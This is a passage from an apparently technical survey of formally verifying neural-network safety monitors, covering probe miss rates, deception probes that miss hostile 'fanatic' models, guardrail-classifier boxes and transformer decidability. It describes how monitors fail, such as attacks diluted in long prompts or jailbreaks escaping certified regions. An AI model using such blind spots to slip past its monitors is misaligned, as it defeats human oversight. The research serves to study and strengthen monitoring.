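|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long-prompt attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
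| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the rest of the text dilutes the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request contributes 1/9,000 of the average. A verifier might well be able to prove that the probe does not flag a given long prompt, but the proof would provide almost no evidence that the prompt is harmless, because the probe misses 99% of long-prompt attacks.

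The other linear probe is trained the same way, but at run time it keeps a moving average in which each new token's score counts for half, and it reports the highest value reached. This one change removes nearly all the misses on long prompts, but the probe then flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security. The name "cyber-offensive probe" fits both designs equally well, but a certificate for one would mean something very different from a certificate for the other.

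Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold c to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so c does not mark a point at which prompts become malicious. That weighting is reasonable for a product that mostly serves harmless users. A developer who wanted a certificate of silence to rule out attacks would need a much lower threshold, and the certified claim would then be harder to prove and often false.

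The training labels don't determine which probe training produces, either. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. A probe from another starting point often did much better on the test data. All 100 probes were trained on the same labels, so different predicates can fit those labels about equally well and still classify new data differently.

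*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn superficial patterns. In three open models, the hidden states of malicious prompts clustered with those of "cleaned" prompts with a different meaning. The probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, although the same models were very accurate when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. This suggests that a better predicate exists, perhaps one based on the model's own answer. But using that answer wouldn't guarantee that the predicate picks out harmfulness, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks when asked.

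A deception probe might correctly detect deception and still miss what the developer is worried about. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, both of which were hostile in nearly all the situations where they were meant to be. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent had a detection rate of 100% on one version and 0% on the other. The undetected version is the "fanatic" of the title, which is hostile but has nothing to hide. On that reading, a certificate that the probe never fires would be true and accurately labelled, but the model would still be hostile. However, the probe was not a reliable test of deception. It had a 38% detection rate on the original model, which was not hostile at all, and in the last nine layers the original had the highest rate of the three. More generally, a model can come to represent a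 property in ways that an existing probe misses.

### Concept predicates in an image classifier

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* has probably come closest to verifying statements about named concepts. It is the source of the truck rule, which requires wheels to be represented more strongly than ears, and it sets out to check such rules in ResNet18, an image classifier with a 512-entry hidden state before its last layer. It defines concepts using CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a common space. The direction q for "wheels" is the average of CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo containing wheels".

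They then fitted a map z = Mh + d from ResNet18's hidden state h to CLIP's vector for the same image. Wheels outweigh ears if z has a higher cosine similarity to q_wheels than to q_ears. The length of z appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

u·(Mh + d) > 0, where u = q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ − q_ears/‖q_ears‖.

The concept predicate is a linear probe on h, so it has the same form as a linear deception probe. Its weights, however, come from captions and a fitted map instead of labelled examples of wheels.

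The researchers built 522 comparisons from the dataset's ten classes and 18 annotated attributes. They tested these on held-out images and tried to prove only those that had held on more than 95% of the training images. They defined the regions directly in the space of hidden states, which left only the last layer to analyze. That layer is linear, so each query was a linear program that took a few seconds at most.

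Most possible images are noise, so the researchers did not try to cover them all. For the class "truck", they used a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each hidden-state entry over all dataset images that the network classified as trucks. They also tried a smaller box that left out misclassified images. Finally, they grouped images by shared patterns of neuron activity and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

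The rules failed by smaller margins as the boxes shrank, and different rules failed in different boxes. Only two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes satisfied all the rules, and each of these three contained a single point. When the researchers tested CLIP itself as the classifier, every query had a counterexample, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average image of the class. The rules had passed a 95% test on real images, so passing that test did not reliably indicate that a verifier could prove a rule.

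A counterexample could mean that the classifier uses the wrong features, that the predicate doesn't track wheels, or that the box contains hidden states no real image produces. The researchers often suspected noise in the boxes, but a failed proof doesn't show which explanation is right. A successful proof, as they acknowledge, would be sound only relative to the meaning that CLIP and the fitted map give to each concept. The map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. For one picture of a plane, CLIP's own vector gave "plane", but the vector mapped from ResNet18 gave "ship", the same wrong answer as ResNet18. This may be desirable in a predicate about the classifier's internal state, but it means that "wheels are present" can't be read as a claim about the picture.

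### Whether neurons have stable meanings

A user could write the predicate in terms of a unit that the network formed in training, instead of fitting a direction. The obvious choice is a neuron, one of the intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward network. A limit on one neuron's value is about the simplest possible hidden-state predicate, and it would need no probe if the neuron had a single known meaning.

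For years most interpretability researchers thought this was hopeless, because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this view for AlexNet, an early image classifier. It finds that single-neuron explanations are less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

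In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. By a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations are counted separately, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually respond to a wider range of inputs during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

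Other recent work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model given these descriptions could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

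Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on inputs that seem unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" for both. If a user found this neuron active on hacking prompts and named it "password cracking", the resulting certificates would be about the name John.

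Critics have mostly questioned how far these results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how clean neurons look depends on the prompts studied, and that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues found when they removed the weakest 92% of activations. Across the Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest. A large model's neurons may therefore be readable even though each computation uses far more of them than a short predicate could include.

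The evidence seems to favour the newer view on the narrow question of whether strong activations of single neurons usually make sense, but this is of limited help to verification. The 90%, 95% and 1% are frequencies over sampled text, while a certificate covers every point in a region, and a verifier searches for exactly the points where a neuron's usual meaning might fail. Meanings are also clearest when a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations. A proof that a neuron never reaches that range rules out its well-understood behaviour, but the concept could still be present weakly, or in other neurons. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search,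 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Most probes read the hidden state, which all the neurons add to, rather than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the hidden state but not in the neurons, because the hidden state has a greater need for compression. If so, a probe's direction could pick up several concepts even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

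In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges a more basic assumption behind thresholds, that moving further along a direction means more of the same property. Hewitt found a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the model's activations. Hewitt searched for this vector by optimization and accepts that linear probes work well, so ordinary text may rarely produce anything like it. But a region defined by limits on vectors can contain states that no ordinary text produces, and a proof about that region has to cover those too.

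### Implications that need no label

One reply is that verification can do without labels. Prophecy's rules, in which a neuron pattern implies a network output, are true or false whatever the pattern means. The neuron patterns that defined the smallest boxes in the ResNet18 experiment had no names either. The problems with probes therefore don't affect such rules or their use in speeding up proofs about outputs.

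For a safety monitor, the corresponding rule is "if the probe does not fire, no forbidden token ranks first". This rule can hold whether or not the probe tracks malicious intent, because the list of forbidden tokens defines what the rule prohibits. But a developer who can write that list can also use ordinary software to block those tokens as the model produces them, without a probe or a proof. The rule adds assurance that the probe will give a warning before the block is needed.

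Label-free rules don't work for deception, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. No condition on the output alone can therefore serve as the rule's "then" clause. If a developer adds a truth probe to supply the condition, the rule depends on labelled examples again. Label-free rules therefore can't cover the cases that made people want to look inside the model.

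## The set of inputs a certificate covers

A certificate that covered only inputs nobody sends would be of little use, even if the probe tracked deception perfectly. For images, verification researchers usually define the input set as a small ball around one picture, meaning every image that differs from it by at most ε at each pixel. This works because every point in the ball is itself an image and looks almost identical to the original.

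Tokens are discrete, so a prompt has no continuous region of text around it and cannot be changed by an amount like 0.01. Even replacing a single token, the smallest possible substitution, can reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Two prompts can also mean the same thing without sharing any words.

Even for images, small balls cover few real inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* measured how far apart images of the same handwritten digit are. For every digit, even the closest pair differed at some pixel by well over 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Certificates for balls of that size around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

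A useful region must contain inputs that people send and be small enough for a proof to succeed. The candidates for text are lists of prompts, boxes around text embeddings, sets of inputs that activate the same neurons, and regions defined directly in a hidden layer.

### Lists of prompts

A user can define the set by listing its prompts. If a template allows ten synonyms at each of four positions, there are 10,000 prompts, and running the model on all of them shows whether the property holds, without a verifier. But each further position multiplies the number by ten. With 20 positions there are 10^20 prompts, which would take about three million years at a million prompts per second. The set of all 20-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^20 members, or about 10^94.

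A verifier can cover a long list of inputs without checking each one. At each position, the user draws a box around the vectors of the ten synonyms, and a single query then covers all 10^20 combinations. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that have handled word substitutions in roughly this way since 2019, mostly for classifiers with about 100,000 parameters.

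The boxes also contain vectors that don't correspond to any word. A statement proved for the whole box still holds for every listed prompt, but the extra vectors make the proof harder to find. They also make a failure hard to interpret, because the verifier may find a counterexample between two words even when the statement holds for all 10^20 prompts. The same is true of every region below that contains more than real text.

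Someone also has to decide which prompts go on the list. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody can read 10^20 prompts to check that they still mean the same thing. A list works well for an application that fills a fixed form with values from known menus, because it can contain every prompt the model will receive, but it works poorly for jailbreaks because an attacker can write a prompt that isn't on it.

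### Boxes around embedded text

The example query for a deception probe in the first section let every entry of the prompt's token vectors vary by up to 0.01. If replacing any token with another would change at least one entry by more than 0.01, this region contains infinitely many vectors but only the original prompt, which the user could have tested by running the model once. The certificate covers new text only if the region is wide enough to include another token's vector.

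Most work on this problem instead represents a whole sentence as a single vector. An encoder, itself a language model, produces the vector, and a small classifier takes it as input. Most vectors do not correspond to any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

One study used 3,400 questions that ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine, which some legislation would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The researchers drew a region around the 30-entry vector representing each question, then used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and Marabou, a complete one, to check whether the classifier recognized every point in the region as such a question. They also made about 144,500 altered versions of the questions, with changes such as typos, missing words and different word order, and counted how many fell inside any of the regions.

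| Region around each question | Altered questions inside | Regions ERAN proved | Regions Marabou proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | not reported |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% | 1.79% |
| Box around word-level rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain very few of the altered questions. Each has sides of 0.01, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.01^30, or 10^−60. The larger cubes contain many more of the altered questions, but the verifiers could prove almost nothing about them.

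The boxes in the last row follow a method from *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool for building such regions. The user embeds a sentence together with several rewordings, rotates the axes to fit the resulting points, and draws the smallest box around them. These boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes but score better on both measures, so shape matters as well as size. When Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside such boxes, Marabou verified 45% of the boxes. Together the boxes fill about 6 parts in 10^23 of the space spanned by the dataset but hold nearly half of the altered questions, because almost all of that space is far from any of these sentences.

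The encoder also affects the result. A later experiment added paraphrases written by a chatbot and filtered out poor ones. The proved boxes contained 22% of the reworded questions about machines and 71% of the reworded medical queries. With a much larger encoder based on GPT, these figures fell to 14% and 25% because its boxes were far bigger.

A verified box can also contain text that doesn't belong there. One of the original questions says that the writer likes chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. The chatbot that Casadio and colleagues used for rewording turned this into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the vectors for both questions lie in a verified box, the classifier provably labels the reworded question as one about being a machine, which it isn't. The proof is still correct, but the box covers a question it should exclude. Such errors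 were rare in the experiment with filtered paraphrases. At most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for questions about machines showed one, and none of the boxes for medical queries did.

The same group turned these boxes into safeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition. Each of its 1,080 queries pairs a 30-dimensional box with a two-layer classifier that has 128 hidden neurons. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the intended label throughout the box. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, two tools settled every query, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. SuperSimple, the tool that never splits cases, also found all 662 counterexamples.

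Proving properties of these boxes is therefore no longer the main difficulty. However, the query excludes the encoder, so a counterexample counts without proof that any sentence produces it. The 662 violations concern vectors, and some may never affect a user.

### Patterns of active neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes using the set of all inputs that turn certain neurons on and certain others off, instead of a ball or box. A ReLU neuron is on, or active, if its output is positive. In the two-neuron network from the first section, for example, both neurons are on exactly when x1 is greater than the absolute value of x2, so the region is a triangle.

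To find a pattern for one digit, the researchers run the network on all training images of that digit. A neuron joins the "on" list if it is active for at least a share δ of them, and the "off" list if it is active for at most 1 − δ. The pattern ignores all other neurons. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, which makes the pattern stricter and the region smaller. The effect on the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 is large:

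| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows this pattern as 1. The certificate covers 84% of the test images, whereas balls around the training images covered none of them. The pattern also makes the proof easier, because the verifier doesn't have to split cases on the listed neurons. Marabou also proved at this δ that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1, for any pair of digits, the researchers could construct an input that followed both patterns.

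The digit 1 is the most favourable case. The patterns for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of their test images. The networks are also small, with four or six layers of 256 neurons. A pattern may also include neurons close to the output. If the last layers behave as they do for a 1, the network will naturally label the input 1, so such a pattern can be nearly equivalent to the label itself.

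For a language model, a certificate of this kind might be "whenever these neurons are on, the deception probe's score exceeds c". A monitor could run the model on a prompt and check whether the neurons match the pattern. But nobody could tell in advance which prompts would match, and a jailbreak that changes the state of one listed neuron takes the prompt out of the region. Many large models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their neurons have no sharp boundary between on and off. Fixing the neurons would still leave attention nonlinear. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* leaves transformers to future work.

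### Boxes in a hidden layer

The region can also be defined directly over hidden states instead of inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a chatbot for harmful content. They trained three, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses the text into one hidden state h in its last layer and flags the text if σ(w·h + b) exceeds a threshold τ. This final step has the same form as a linear probe.

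The property to prove is that the classifier flags every point in a region of harmful hidden states. If the region is a box in which entry h_i lies between l_i and u_i, no search is necessary. Each term w_i·h_i can be minimized separately, by taking l_i where w_i is positive and u_i where it is negative, so the lowest raw score in the box is

z_min = b + Σ_i min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i).

The property holds exactly when σ(z_min) > τ. The calculation takes one pass over the entries and gives the exact minimum.

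A case with two entries shows what can go wrong. Let the score be 2·x1 − x2, with anything above zero flagged, and let the known harmful texts have hidden states (0.5, 0) and (1, 1.5). They score 1 and 0.5, so the classifier catches both. The smallest box around them has x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1.5. The formula gives

z_min = 2·0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5,

at the corner (0.5, 1.5). The box therefore contains a violation, although neither harmful text is anywhere near it. In the known examples a high x2 came with a high x1, and the box loses that connection, as separate intervals did in the two-neuron network. On the straight line between the two points, the score never drops below 0.5.

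Kezins and colleagues built their boxes from 10,000 harmful examples in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of hate speech. They rotated the axes to fit the examples, as in *ANTONIO*, and rotated the weights to match, which leaves every score unchanged. They tried one box around all the examples and several smaller boxes around clusters. They also tried two thresholds, one that best balanced misses against false alarms and a lower one that missed none of 100 harmful test examples. The two thresholds were the same for the Llama classifier. They found a violation with every combination of boxes and threshold.

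Kezins and colleagues correctly conclude that all three classifiers have verifiable safety holes, but the boxes contribute little to this finding. Some of the examples used to build them already scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against balanced thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A box contains every example it was drawn around, so any box that included one of these was certain to contain a violation. Kezins and colleagues reasonably cite the low scores as evidence that the violations are more than an artefact of the box's shape, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 examples would have revealed the same failures. A more informative test would leave out the misclassified examples, redraw the boxes and check whether violations remain.

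The worst corner combines the least favourable value of every entry, so it becomes more extreme as entries are added. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries that vary independently, follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the score. Among 10,000 examples, each entry ranges over nearly four standard deviations on either side of its mean. The score at the worst corner is then roughly 250 (4·√4,096) of its own standard deviations below its mean. Real entries don't contribute equally, so the true distance is probably smaller, but most classifiers would probably still fail the test.

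For GPT-2, some violations may be correct decisions. When Kezins and colleagues built a box from 9,900 of the examples and tested it on new ones, its precision was 56%, so at least 44 of 100 harmless test examples were inside it. At the balanced threshold, the classifier correctly cleared 75 of 100 harmless examples. If these were the same 100, as seems likely, the classifier cleared at least 19 harmless examples that were inside the box, and each counts as a violation of the property.

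The Llama box has the opposite fault. It contained only 23% of the new harmful examples, so even a successful proof would have left out 77% of them. Splitting it into clusters raised this to 28% at best. Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads harmful content over a wide and scattered region. A simpler explanation may account for much of it. Along any one axis, a new example from the same source is more extreme than all 9,900 old ones with probability 2/9,901. With 4,096 axes it has 4,096 chances to fall outside, and if these are independent, it stays inside with probability

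(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 44%.

For the standard GPT-2, which has 768 entries, the same formula gives 86%, close to the study's 83%. Rotating the axes to fit the old examples lowers the figure further, especially when there are only about twice as many examples as axes.

The most serious limitation is that the proof covers only the last linear layer. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the rest of the transformer to future work. The lowest value of a linear score over the smallest convex region containing the examples is the lowest score among the examples. A box therefore adds to ordinary testing only by covering space outside that region, where there may be no text. The certificate also doesn't help with a new text, because computing the text's score takes no more work than checking whether the text lies in the box.

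A proof over a hidden-layer region would be more useful if the user defined the region several layers below the probe, because the proof would then have to cover the computation in between. To connect the region to prompts, the verifier would also need bounds on the layers below it, which a later section covers.

### Whether any prompt reaches the corner

In the two-entry case, the same box can contain a harmless violation or a harmful one, depending on how the network computes x1 and x2. If x2 always equals 3·x1 − 1.5, no prompt can reach (0.5, 1.5) and the violation is harmless. If x1 responds to insults and x2 to sarcasm, somebody could probably write a text with few insults and a lot of sarcasm, and the classifier would miss it.

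A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2^4,096 corners, or about 10^1,233, but there are only about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, so nearly all corners correspond to no 20-token prompt. Prompts would need to be about 260 tokens long for there to be as many prompts as corners. Some prompt could still come close to the worst corner, particularly if an attacker searches for one.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves the related result that steering a model by adding a vector to its hidden states almost surely moves them to values that no prompt produces. A violation still matters, because a prompt doesn't have to hit the corner exactly. In the two-entry case, scores are below zero in a triangle that fills a twelfth of the box, and any prompt that lands there escapes the classifier. The study leaves open how close real prompts come to steered states.

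*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in GPT-type models, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, even at the last token alone. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time, by trying each token in the vocabulary until the hidden state matches. Recovering 20 tokens takes at most a million trials. These results suggest that Kezins and colleagues go too far when they write that turning a counterexample back into text is fundamentally impossible because a single vector compresses the whole prompt.

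However, the algorithm needs the hidden state at every position, as does the problem studied in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). A counterexample from a box supplies only the hidden state at the last position. Without the other states, the obvious method is to search all 10^94 prompts, and if no prompt produced the vector, there is no text to recover. Someone who finds a violation would do better to look for a text that scores low, which is ordinary red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail).

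### A Gaussian mixture in place of the box

Kezins and colleagues also tried a region without hard edges. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the hidden states of the 10,000 harmful examples, and calculated how much of it the classifier flags. If component k has weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k, its raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean w·μ_k + b and variance wᵀΣ_k w. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the flagged share is

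P = Σ_k π_k · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − w·μ_k − b) / √(wᵀΣ_k w))].

At the balanced threshold, the result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The table lists these figures alongside the classifiers' results on the 100 harmful and 100 harmless test examples.

| Classifier | Threshold | Share of mixture flagged | Harmful examples flagged | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
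| GPT-2, balanced | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, lower | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, balanced | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, lower | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

The mixture avoids the problem of the worst corner because it gives almost no weight to combinations of entries far from any example. But its figures don't match the test results. Llama caught all 100 harmful test examples, but its share under the mixture is only 80%. BERT caught 86, and its share is 55%. These gaps are too large to be chance, so either the test examples differ from the other harmful ones or the bell curves fit badly. A poor fit is likely for Llama, because 10,000 examples are too few to estimate how 4,096 entries vary together. Kezins and colleagues therefore treated the entries within each component as uncorrelated, which can make the calculated spread of the scores too wide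 or too narrow.

The same share could be estimated without assuming a distribution. The classifier turns each hidden state into a single number, so one could count how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold and calculate a margin of error with standard statistics. The formula is exact for the fitted mixture, but harmful prompts may not follow that mixture. A later section covers other distribution-based guarantees, which sample the inputs directly.

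## Soundness, completeness and what can be decided in principle

A verification query consists of a predicate and an input region. A complete verifier eventually settles every query, but it can take impractically long. For ReLU networks, every known complete method needs exponential time in the worst case. For some idealized transformers, no program can settle every query, however long it runs.

### A logic puzzle as a linear probe

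In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

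The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes 1 for true and 0 for false and represents "X1 or X2 or X3" by

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3).

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a clause contains "not X3", 1 − x3 replaces x3. The sum of these expressions over k clauses is k exactly when every clause is true.

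But the input region is a box, so the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting them all to 0.5 would give every clause the value 1, even in a puzzle with no solution. To prevent this, Bollig adds a second expression for each variable,

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative in between.

The same pieces can be used to build a predicate on a hidden state. The ReLU outputs are the entries of the hidden state, and a linear probe adds the clause expressions to k times the second expression for each variable. Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers this score, because the weighted second expression rises by at least as much as the clause expressions fall. The highest score is therefore k if the puzzle has a solution and at most k − 1 if it doesn't. A verifier that could always decide whether the score is at most k − 0.5 could solve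 any 3SAT puzzle, so verification is already this hard for a linear probe on a single ReLU layer.

Although a counterexample is always short, a proof that none exists may be long. This matters for the plan to require competition tools to output proofs of their "unsatisfiable" results. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study whether any prompt makes a language model reveal a secret. They show that, unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, no scheme can give every leak-free model a proof that is both short and quick to check.

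Verification can be harder with activation functions other than ReLU. Bollig considers networks that also use certain smooth functions, including the logistic function and tanh, with a specification language that allows unrestricted quantifiers over exact real numbers. Deciding every statement in this language is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed about exponentials, which Bollig lists as open. Attention also contains exponentials, so a similar question arises for a transformer over a continuous box.

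### Transformers and the length of the text

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any text makes a transformer encoder produce a given output. In an encoder, tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The answer depends on how long the text may be and how precisely the model calculates. Their results also hold if the output only has to reach a threshold c, as in a query about a probe's score.

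| Length of text | Assumptions about the model | Can one program settle every query? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Hardmax attention, expressive positional embeddings, exact numbers | No |
| Unlimited | The same, with bits per number growing as the logarithm of the length | No |
| At most n, with n written as n strokes | Any encoder that runs in polynomial time | Yes; NP-complete |
| At most n, with n written in binary | Any encoder that runs in polynomial time | Yes; NEXPTIME-complete |
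| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, repeating positional embeddings, softmax or hardmax | Yes, in NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, any positional embeddings | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |

Hardmax attention divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The positional embeddings in the first row encode each token's position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. The two completeness results assume that the class of encoders includes the hardmax encoders in that row.

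The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle has a set of tiles, rules about which tiles may sit beside or above each other, and a required first and last tile. The task is to decide whether any triangle of tiles, with one in the first row, two in the second and so on, obeys the rules. No program can do this for every set of tiles, because the rows can record the successive steps of a computer program, and a correct triangle then exists only if that program halts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build a four-layer encoder that accepts a list of tiles only if the list forms a correct triangle. The encoder works out each tile's row and column from the positional sums and uses hardmax attention to find the neighbouring tiles.

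Logarithmic precision doesn't help, because the numbers grow only polynomially with the length of the text. In a text of a million tokens, the positional sums reach about 5 × 10^11, which fits in 39 bits.

The two rows for bounded length describe the same problem, and the verifier has the same work to do in both. They differ in how the length limit is written. A limit of a million tokens takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description, and a million-token text is about as long as the unary description but exponentially longer than the binary one. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the hardest of them provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

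Attention computed with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a long enough text must contain stretches that can be removed without changing the output. If any text violates the property, then so does one of at most exponential length, and a program can stop searching at that length. For a large model, this limit is far longer than any real prompt.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax, the attention that real models use, also leads to undecidability. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed that it does, even with two layers and no positional information. Their transformers multiply by averaging. In a text with three a's, two b's and an end marker, averaging over all six tokens gives the share of a's, 3/6. If every b then carries 3/6 and the other tokens carry 0, the next average is (3/6)·(2/6),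 the product of the shares of a's and b's. A transformer can therefore check whether the token counts solve a polynomial equation, and no program can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

### Probes and decoder-only models

The theorems on encoders also apply to probes. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange define an encoder as an embedding, a stack of layers, and an output function that turns the last token's vector into a number. A transformer cut at layer l with a linear probe attached fits this definition, with w·h + b as its output function, so a program can decide any property of the probe that it can decide for encoders in general. The hardness results also hold for probes. Suppose the four-layer tiling network stores its result in one entry of the hidden state, and 60 more layers are stacked on top. A probe that reads this entry at layer four is as hard to verify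 as the original network.

Most language models are decoder-only, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The tiling network's tokens also attend to later ones, so its proof doesn't apply directly to decoders, but similar results hold for them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies attention heads that each copy from a single highest-scoring token. Deciding whether such a model accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NEXPTIME-complete. This remains true if tokens can attend only to earlier ones and heads resolve ties in favour of the most recent token. If ties go to the earliest token instead, the problem is in NEXPTIME.

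C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs convert into softmax decoders, transformers that look only backwards. *The Counting Power of Transformers* cites a proof that verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) applies this to testing and concludes that no computable formula gives how long example texts must be to determine which C-RASP program produced them. For a fragment of C-RASP equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, exponential length is enough. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) finds that, with fixed precision, each attention head in a decoder without positional embeddings has only finitely many possible states as it reads from left to right.

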